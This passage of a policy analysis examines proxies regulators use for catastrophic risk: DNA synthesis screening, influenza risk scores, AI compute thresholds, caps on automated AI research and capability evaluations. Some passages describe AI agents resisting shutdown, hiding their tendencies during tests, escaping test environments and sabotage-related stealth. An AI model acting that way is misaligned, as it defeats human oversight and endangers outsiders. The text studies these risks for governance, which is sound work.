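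The software checks how closely ordered DNA resembles known sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes *best match*, the method in the US screening framework of 2024. Suppliers compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with databases of known sequences. They also checked the protein that the stretch would produce, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The software flagged the order if the closest match belonged to a select agent (or, for foreign orders, to an organism under export control), unless the identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism.

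Best match gives a clear answer, but it depends on the same list as the select agent rules, so a sequence from an unlisted dangerous organism passes. Scientists also criticised its reliance on the single closest match when the government recommended the method in 2010. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes the alternative, adopted by an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, in which a person reviews all the matches. This allows for judgement, but two reviewers may reach different conclusions, and each review takes staff time.

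### When AI rewrites the sequence

Software that looks for familiar sequences can miss unfamiliar ones that do the same job, because proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. AI tools for protein design, used mostly in medicine and industry, have made such alternatives much easier to find.

Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether this would defeat DNA screening. They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern on a computer into tens of thousands of variants. Other software then predicted how closely each variant would keep the original's structure, as a guide to whether it would still work. Finally, they ran the variants through four screening programs of the kind suppliers use.

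The programs did not detect the redesigned sequences reliably, and their performance varied widely. The researchers told the developers about the problem, and the developers updated their software. The updated programs detected on average about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep the original function. Suppliers had the fixes before the paper appeared in October 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

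The 97% figure depends on a computer prediction of which variants were "likely to function", because the researchers did not make the proteins. Some of the variants that the programs missed might have been harmless, and some of those excluded as unlikely to work might have been dangerous. The figure also reflects the design tools of the time. A supplier would need to repeat the test as the tools improve, and Hindustan Times argues that somebody has to pay for this upkeep.

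### Screening for function

A more ambitious remedy is to screen sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. A screener that could recognise a toxin by its effect would catch it even if its sequence were unlike anything in a database. It could also pass the many genes in a dangerous bacterium that only perform basic tasks, such as copying DNA. The US health department supported a move in this direction when it told suppliers that screening should expand, as knowledge and methods allow, to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity (HHS, 2023).

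The condition about knowledge and methods is hard to meet. Biologists don't know what many genes do, and a gene's effect often depends on its surroundings. A protein that helps bacteria cling to human cells may contribute to disease in one species and be harmless in another that normally lives in the gut. A sequence can also be dangerous only in combination with others. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence of harmful function is enough to flag an order, and a low threshold would flag much ordinary research.

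Suppliers encountered this problem in 2026. The 2024 framework's wider definition of dangerous sequences was due to take effect on 13 October. Eleven days before the deadline, the lawyer Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would have to catch sequences "dangerous because of what they do", but that the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to do so.

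On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger screening laws, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening software and try to defeat it. NIST will also maintain the list and the algorithm that determine which sequences count as dangerous, so its work will largely decide whether suppliers screen for resemblance or function. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

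The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. A new machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Older machines are a gap, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the journal *Science* in comments reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. She added that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague and its minimum length still left room for evasion.

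The largest gap is that privately funded buyers are outside the policy. NTI expects some suppliers to screen everyone anyway, since they serve both kinds of customer, but a company with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. Gammack likewise complains, from the industry's side, that a supplier who skips screening may win the order. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would address this by directing the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A related bill is before the House.

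No US law can bind a foreign supplier with no American customers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that screening could still spread abroad, because foreign companies would have to adopt it to sell in the American market. This would work best on large exporters, but a determined buyer would look for a supplier that doesn't need American customers.

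### Scoring animal influenza viruses

Screening and research rules target pathogens that people make or modify. Influenza pandemics have usually begun with animal viruses, and health agencies can't study every such virus in equal depth. After the 2009 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool to decide which ones deserve the most attention.

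Experts score a virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements. Four concern the virus: its genetic variation, how well it attaches to human cells, whether it spreads between laboratory animals, and whether antiviral drugs work against it. Three concern its likely effect on people, namely existing immunity, the severity of the disease, and how closely the virus matches available vaccine strains. The last three are how widespread it is globally, which animals it infects, and how often people have caught it.

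The CDC uses these scores to estimate how likely the virus is to gain the ability to spread steadily from person to person (*emergence*) and how badly it would affect public health if it did (*impact*). Each estimate is a weighted average of the element scores, and the weights differ between the two. With only three elements, for example, scores of 4, 7 and 9 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give (4 × 0.5) + (7 × 0.3) + (9 × 0.2) = 5.9.

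In 2024 the CDC assessed an H5N1 virus from a Texas dairy worker infected during an outbreak in cattle. The virus scored about 5.8 for emergence and 6.1 for impact, both moderate. An H7N9 bird flu virus from 2017 had scored higher, at 6.5 and 7.5. H7N9 has not caused a pandemic, and human cases became rare after China began vaccinating poultry against it. Nobody can tell from this whether the score was too high or vaccination prevented a pandemic.

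The CDC describes the tool as evaluative, not predictive. A score of 6 does not mean a 60% chance of a pandemic, or twice the danger of a score of 3. The tool helps officials decide which viruses to study further and which vaccine strains to prepare. False alarms do fairly little harm, because preparing an unnecessary vaccine strain costs little compared with a pandemic.

The scores depend partly on the kind of research that the July policy restricts. Experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets identified genetic changes that officials can look for in wild viruses. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the new limits could weaken preparation for outbreaks. Supporters of the limits would reply that a laboratory accident with such a virus could itself start a pandemic.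 A regulator who restricts an experiment to reduce one danger may lose information about another.

### Predicting pandemics or detecting them

The influenza tool scores only viruses that someone has already collected. In *The Global Virome Project* (2018), Carroll, Daszak and colleagues proposed collecting far more. They estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.67 million undiscovered viruses from the families most relevant to people, and that between 631,000 and 827,000 of them might be able to infect humans. Their plan was to find most of these viruses over ten years for about $1.2 billion, so that researchers could look for the most threatening ones and prepare in advance.

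Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) argued in *Nature* that cataloguing animal viruses would not predict pandemics, and that the money would do more good if health agencies spent it on surveillance of people. Very few animal viruses cause a human epidemic, so scientists have few cases to learn from about what makes a virus dangerous. Viruses also keep evolving, so a catalogue would start to go out of date as soon as researchers compiled it. Holmes and colleagues preferred to watch for unusual infections in people, especially where people and animals often meet, and to sequence and share the viruses quickly.

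The low base rate strengthens their argument. Suppose a catalogue contained 700,000 viruses that could infect people, and ten of them could start a pandemic. A test that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 7,000 false positives. Fewer than one in 700 flagged viruses could start a pandemic, and no existing test is nearly that accurate.

Defenders of virus discovery can answer that a catalogue of viruses is useful even if scientists can't use it to identify the next pandemic virus. Knowing the range of viruses in a family could help them design vaccines and diagnostic tests that work for many of its members. Research on earlier coronaviruses did speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines, but the most useful research was on the SARS and MERS viruses, which doctors had found in sick people. Discovery also carries risks, because collectors can catch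 the viruses they handle, and a public list of the most dangerous ones could help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic.

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, scientists had spent years watching H5N1 in Asian birds, but the pandemic came from an H1N1 virus in pigs. *Origins of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in swine in Mexico* (Mena, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) traced the virus to central Mexico. The virus combined genes from North American and Eurasian pig influenza viruses. Few people had been sampling pigs in Mexico, so its immediate ancestors had circulated undetected for years.

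Supporters of virus discovery see this as evidence that researchers had collected too few viruses. More sampling of pigs might well have found the ancestors. But influenza viruses swap genes when they infect the same animal, so finding the ancestors would not have shown which combination would spread among people. A project focused on wild animals might not have sampled pigs at all.

Surveillance of people did find the virus, though not very early. In April 2009 American laboratories identified it in two children in California who had no known contact with pigs, when it was already spreading in Mexico. Scientists soon shared its genetic sequence and manufacturers began work on a vaccine, but most of the American supply arrived after the autumn wave had peaked, too late to prevent most infections.

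## Using features of AI development as proxies

Unlike influenza evolution, training a large AI model takes planning, because a company has to reserve thousands of chips months ahead. Regulators can therefore attach duties to how a developer builds a model, before they know what it can do. The feature they use most is training compute. Researchers and California officials have proposed two others: building agents that plan over long periods, and using AI to do AI research.

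### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by processing text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers commonly estimate the compute this takes as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10^25. These figures roughly match those for two of Meta's Llama 3 models.

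The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold between the two. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer of the 405-billion model would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The developer could avoid most of these duties by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The developer of the 70-billion model would have only the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

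California's SB 53 applies to neither model, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to exceed that threshold. A company that trains or starts training such a model must publish information about it on release and report critical safety incidents to the state.

Heavier duties apply if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, as the office explains in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same revenue figure. Singer,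 Ziosi and colleagues report that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

The 10^26 figure first appeared in a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Training Compute Thresholds* leaves open whether a separate biological threshold makes sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories. The tools' abilities also depend more on data quality.

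### The case for a compute filter

Heim and Koessler base their case in *Training Compute Thresholds* on *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute. Fewer errors usually mean greater capability, and so greater potential for harm.

Outsiders can also check how much computation a training run uses. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 of these chips a year. In practice it would take more, because chips rarely reach full speed. A company that rents out chips would almost certainly notice a customer of that size, and the developer has to plan such a run in advance.

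The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society. The number of users indicates how many people a platform could harm, but not whether it is harmful. Heim and Koessler want compute to play the same limited role, with the safeguards a developer needs based on capability tests. They add that any precautions required from the start should end if they prove unnecessary.

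Regulators could set a compute threshold above all existing models, among the most advanced, or lower. A threshold above all existing models covers only those whose abilities nobody has seen yet, while a lower one provides a margin of safety but includes more harmless models. In 2024, the American threshold was probably above every existing model, and the European one covered only a handful. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that developers had trained more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

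### How the threshold loses its meaning

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model that outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released the year before. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much training compute.

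Such reversals happen partly because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which means training became almost three times as efficient each year. The table shows how the requirements for a capability that initially needs 10^26 operations would fall if that rate continued. The costs start from Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million to rent chips for a run of that size. The calculation uses a doubling time of 2.1 years for the amount of compute a dollar buys.

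| Years later | Compute needed | Chip rental | Position against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million | At California's, above the EU's |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $17 million | Above the EU's only |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $4 million | Barely above the EU's |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1 million | Below both |

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 5 to 14 months. After two years, a capability that first took 10^26 operations could therefore need anywhere from about 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold across the whole range.

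More efficient methods weaken a fixed compute threshold more for old dangers than for new ones. The largest developers also use these methods and combine them with more compute, so an unprecedented capability is still likely to appear first in a model above the threshold. The threshold may therefore give regulators early notice of new capabilities for some time. But as those capabilities come to require less compute, regulators won't be able to tell from the threshold who else has them.

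*Distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another, can spread them even faster. In early 2025, researchers led by Niklas Muennighoff trained an existing open model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from a Google model. The result, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost less than $13 at the $1.80 an hour that *Training Compute Thresholds* assumes for that type of chip. The open model already had much of the underlying ability, and mathematics is a narrow test, so this doesn't show that $13 buys a frontier model. But a regulator looking only at the new training would have seen almost no compute used.

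California legislators had tried to anticipate cheap modifications to AI models. Their *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a $10 million threshold for the cost of further training, nearly a million times what the s1 project's training cost.

Developers have also changed how they use compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only *pre-training*, the initial run on a huge body of text, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. This advice is now outdated because developers make heavy use of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for success. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations of each would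 exceed California's threshold under SB 53, which counts both, but would fall below it if the state counted only pre-training. An explanatory recital in the EU Act also includes later training.

Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses when it answers a question. With the same training compute, a model can solve problems in an hour that it would get wrong in a few seconds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the main changes in AI since the veto of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. A user with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than one would expect from its training compute.

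Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. Epoch attributed this to reinforcement learning on a smaller model having become a better use of money than a larger pre-training run. It expected the drop to be temporary, because developers would eventually need larger runs to keep improving. Even a temporary drop can mislead a regulator who assumes that the model with the most compute is the one to examine first.

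Heim and Koessler object that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose of the thresholds, which is to act as a filter. This answers the complaint that some high-compute models are harmless, because false alarms are acceptable in a filter. It is a weaker answer to the evidence on distillation and efficiency, which concerns dangerous models that the filter would miss.

### Changing the threshold or regulating the company

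One remedy is to update the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the state's law each year (Governor of California, 2025), but only legislators can adopt them.

Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Lowering it as efficiency improves would keep it tied to the same capability, but each reduction would bring in more start-ups and university groups and give the regulator more models to oversee. Raising it would keep the number of models manageable, but would mean ignoring capabilities that officials recently considered worrying. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves, because society may also get better at defending itself. If research shows that models of a certain size are harmless, the threshold should rise.

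A rule could also move the threshold automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would raise such a threshold sixteenfold in two years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nine over the same period. A capability that initially required exactly the threshold amount of compute would then require only 1/144 of the new threshold. The rule would continue to cover the newest models but would soon miss the models behind them.

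*Effective compute* adjusts the count for better methods. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations performs as well as one trained by older methods with 10^26, its effective compute is 10^26. But someone has to choose the performance test, and can run it only after training has begun. The measure therefore loses much of what made compute attractive, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now.

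The EU Act lets the Commission consider other criteria alongside compute, including the quality of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Bommasani and colleagues also moved away from relying on compute alone, and *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports that their final version was firmer on this point than their draft. User numbers could draw attention to a cheap model that millions of people rely on, but they would come too late for a model that a company uses only internally or that someone steals before release.

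*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. A company's security, internal use of AI and research methods can all create risk, regardless of which model crosses a threshold. Company-based rules also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. SB 53 partly adopts this approach with its revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

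Revenue is a fairly weak proxy because a revenue test could miss a highly valued AI company for years if it has no sales. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised money in April 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion without having released a product. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a wider set of company measures, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 AI staff. The valuation measure would apply to Safe Superintelligence even with no sales.

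None of these measures would find a small group that distils a dangerous model cheaply. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. Company-based rules are best suited to dangers that only a large organisation can create. To catch cheap copies of existing capabilities, a regulator would need to monitor something else, such as how the copies are used.

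### Restricting long-term planning agents

A compute filter relies on a later test to show whether a model is dangerous. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argue that this test may never be both safe and informative for what they call long-term planning agents. These systems choose between plans according to how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period.

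Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to collect as much reward as possible over many years. People can switch the agent off or change how it receives reward. If the agent is capable enough, its best plan may include stopping them, because their ability to interfere is an obstacle to more reward. This doesn't require the agent to dislike people.

The developer would have difficulty testing for this tendency. A realistic test would have to give the agent an opportunity to escape human control, and if the agent took it, the test could cause the disaster. Good behaviour in a sealed environment with no such opportunity would reveal little. A capable agent might also recognise the test and behave well until its developer released it.

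Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Regulators would decide which capabilities make an agent too dangerous, estimate the resources needed to build one, and control those resources. Developers would have to report on systems that might come close. The proxy is a training goal combined with enough resources to pursue it well, so the rule could apply before there was any behaviour to observe.

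The definition is difficult to apply. Companies want agents that can complete long jobs without help, so a broad definition would cover some of the industry's most valuable products, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid. If the law covered agents trained to plan for more than a week, for example, a developer could train an agent on one-day tasks and write ordinary software that gives it a new task each morning. The combined system might pursue a goal for months, even though none of its training would meet the legal definition.

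Some researchers also question the premise. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it during training, and that the resulting system need not value reward itself. A model trained to fix software might just acquire a habit of fixing software. Cohen and colleagues could respond that an agent with almost any ambitious long-term goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. But it is unclear how often real training produces agents with such goals, so their argument is better support for the claim that the danger is possible than for the claim that it is likely.

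It may also be too pessimistic about testing. In the November 2026 press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, California's governor refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Developers learned from these tests that their models would do this, but the tests also affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The incidents therefore support the claim that tests can be unsafe, but count against the claim that they reveal nothing. They provide little evidence about a more capable agent that can tell when it is being tested.

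Even if regulators accepted the argument, they would probably have to use compute to estimate which developers could build such an agent. Any limit they set would erode in the same way as the thresholds in Europe and California. A ban would also need a workable definition, which does not yet exist. The argument still gives regulators good reason not to treat a clean test result as permission to release a powerful agent.

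### Measuring automated AI research

Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's Government Operations Agency published in November 2026. The report covers *recursive self-improvement*, which the Governor of California describes as a scenario where an AI model can design its own successor without human input. Its recommendations include an emergency shutdown power. It also recommends that companies disclose the compute they use to automate AI development and that the state have authority to cap recursive self-improvement.

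The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, describes it in more detail in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could limit that share.

Compute is a plausible proxy here because AI agents need it both to do the work of researchers and to run the experiments they design. Outsiders currently have little information about either use. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. Pacing this research would be hard without a way to measure it.

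Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 15,000 for research and the rest to serve customers and train its next model. AI agents use 1,000 of the research chips to read results, write code and design experiments, and the other 14,000 run those experiments. Automated research takes 1% of the company's compute if only the agents count, but 15% if their experiments count too. A 10% cap on automated research would force the company to cut back only under the second definition.

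Including the experiments gives a better picture of the resources under the agents' control, but it also gives companies a reason to relabel experiments as human-directed. A company could justify that label by having an employee approve each batch with a click. Wiblin warns that the law would have to define AI research in a way that companies can't evade by relabeling. A definition that is too broad would create false alarms, because engineers have long used software to search automatically for good training settings, and safety researchers use AI agents to look for flaws in models.

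A cap on the share of chips used for automated research also doesn't limit the number used. If the company tripled its chips to 300,000, a 10% cap would allow 30,000 instead of 10,000. More efficient agents could also do more research with the same chips. The state could cap the absolute amount instead, but it would have to keep revising the number, as it does with training thresholds.

The share of compute is also much harder for outsiders to check than the size of a training run. A company that rents out chips can see how many a customer uses, but usually not whether a person or an AI agent chose the experiment. Checking that would require access to the developer's internal records. The report recommends independent evaluators, who could compare the quarterly figures with those records, but Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

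Even an accurately measured share might not reveal the danger that the cap is meant to prevent. One company might use 30% of its compute for automated research while its staff check every important result. Another might use 4% but let agents design, train and approve a new model without review. The second company is closer to the governor's description of recursive self-improvement, yet only the first would breach a 10% cap. To tell them apart, a regulator would also need to know which decisions still require a person's approval and how often people reject what the agents propose.

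These proposals are not law. The news organisation CalMatters reports that legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with legislators to implement the recommendations. Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named several of its measures but not the cap. Hashim and colleagues also report that a revised version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

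The timetable could also make the measurements less useful. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless legislators used an urgent procedure or a special session. Once reporting began, a company could greatly expand its automated research just after filing a quarterly report and not have to disclose the change for three months. If AI research were speeding up as much as supporters of the cap fear, three months might be a large part of the time available to respond. Also requiring immediate notice of any sudden increase would reduce that delay.

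## Capability tests as early warnings

After a compute filter selects a model, somebody has to test what it can do, ideally before its abilities become dangerous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential argument for such tests, written by a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Before training a large model, a developer usually has an earlier generation and some smaller experimental models. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing those first, using the results to forecast the large model's capabilities, and repeating the tests at intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, the developer would delay the training run or train a weaker model. They also wanted the tests to cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could follow a model's progress towards the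 danger level. A test that every model fails until one suddenly passes would reveal the danger only once a model had already reached that level.

### From a threat model to an alert

Google DeepMind built its safety framework on this idea. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to one. When it announced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run these evaluations often enough to get warning before a model reached a critical level.

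Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the procedure worked for cyberattacks. Analysts examined more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, had experts estimate the cost of each stage, and judged how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. They worried that AI could provide enough *uplift*, the improvement a tool makes to a person's chance of success, to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

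A tester can't measure "severe scale" directly. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that the developers' thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe". When a threshold is defined this loosely, whoever chooses the test tasks largely decides what it means.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional to estimate how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The results passed the *alert threshold*, which is set below the critical level to give warning before a model reaches it. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level, kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in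 place and considered the model acceptable to release.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is meant to give the developer time to respond. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The right gap depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. Under the first version of the framework, in 2024, the company aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions of the same model, the company starts with simpler checks and repeats the full assessment only if the model seems to have improved meaningfully. This saves work, but outsiders can no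 longer tell from the framework how much warning the company expects to have.

Starting with cheap tests makes sense for smaller developers too. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from an organisation that tests AI models, starts with low-cost preliminary evaluations and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazard thresholds. A developer whose model passes the cheap tests can move on to exercises in which experts try to get help from the model they couldn't find on the web, and then to trials in which people attempt a real task with and without the model. The later tests provide better evidence, but a trial with human participants can take months. An alert threshold has to be low enough to leave time for these tests and for building safeguards.

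In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model that reaches one may already pose a risk the framework calls "significant but not severe", whereas a model that reaches an alert threshold may soon pose a severe one. The tracked levels are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to the company's announcement, Flynn, King and Dragan's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which it updated for version 3.1.

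### Ruling a danger out

Testers use easy tasks to rule out dangerous abilities. If every model with a dangerous ability could do a task, then a model that fails the task doesn't have the ability, though a model that succeeds might not have it either. Similarly, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim one length probably can't swim the Channel either.

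Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass an easy test 99% of the time, and models without it pass half the time. A model that fails has about a 0.2% chance of having the ability, down from 10%. A model that passes has about an 18% chance, so a pass is weak evidence of danger and a good reason to run a harder test.

Stelling and colleagues call this an *inability argument*, because the conclusion that a model is safe rests on what the model can't do. Google DeepMind made one about sabotage by its own models. Its researchers argued that a model could cause severe harm through sabotage only if it understood its situation and was as stealthy as the best humans. In 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved only three of eleven challenges on awareness of its situation and one of four on stealth. The company applied the same logic to its multiple-choice tests on weapons, which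 cover knowledge it described as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

Most early tests were of this kind. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's tests, Mary Phuong said the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where radical action would be justified. She thought more work was needed on tests that do reach that threshold. Until developers have such tests, they have to decide what to do with a model that does too well on the easy tests to be ruled safe but that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

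Several companies treat a model as dangerous when they can't rule out that it is. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that clearly ruling out the risk of weapons misuse was "not possible", and questions whether the company's tests supported the decision. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model, after placing earlier models one level lower. It confirmed the higher classification in September.

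This rule shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and some of the resulting alarms will be false. Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, because the company had revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm. The revision may have been an improvement, but a regulator who saw only the two results might have concluded that the later model was less capable, even though it scored at least as well on several of the same biology tests.

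The cyber alert has lasted much longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro first triggered it in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro triggered it again that November. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own model card, records the same result for the next version. None of these models reached the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes that the company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for cyberattacks. The tests had therefore given more than a year's notice. However, an alert threshold also roughly indicates that a model is "approaching" the critical level, so the new wording leaves some doubt about how much closer Gemini 4 Argon has come.

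The final judgement is based on expert opinion as well as test scores. Zvi thinks the big developers' decisions have so far seemed reasonable. But he warns that these "holistic" assessments depend on a strong safety culture and fail completely where managers only want to appear safe.

### When a failed test proves little

The inability argument holds only if the dangerous act requires the tested skill. A skill that a model would need to act alone may be unnecessary when it has help. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can supply an ability the model lacks, or hire other people or AI systems to provide it. For example, a model that fails a test of writing its own malicious software could still run an attack with software that a criminal has bought.

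Outside help can also improve after the test. A developer who relies on a failed test should therefore record what help the testers allowed and repeat the test when better help becomes available.

The argument also assumes that the model gave its best performance. The swimmer might have been ill, or might not have known it was a test. Suppose that, in the earlier example, testers make so little effort that dangerous models pass only 70% of the time instead of 99%. A model that fails would then have about a 6% chance of being dangerous, nearly thirty times the earlier figure. The number of failures may not look unusual, so it is easy to overlook how weak the evidence is.

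### Drawing out a model's best performance

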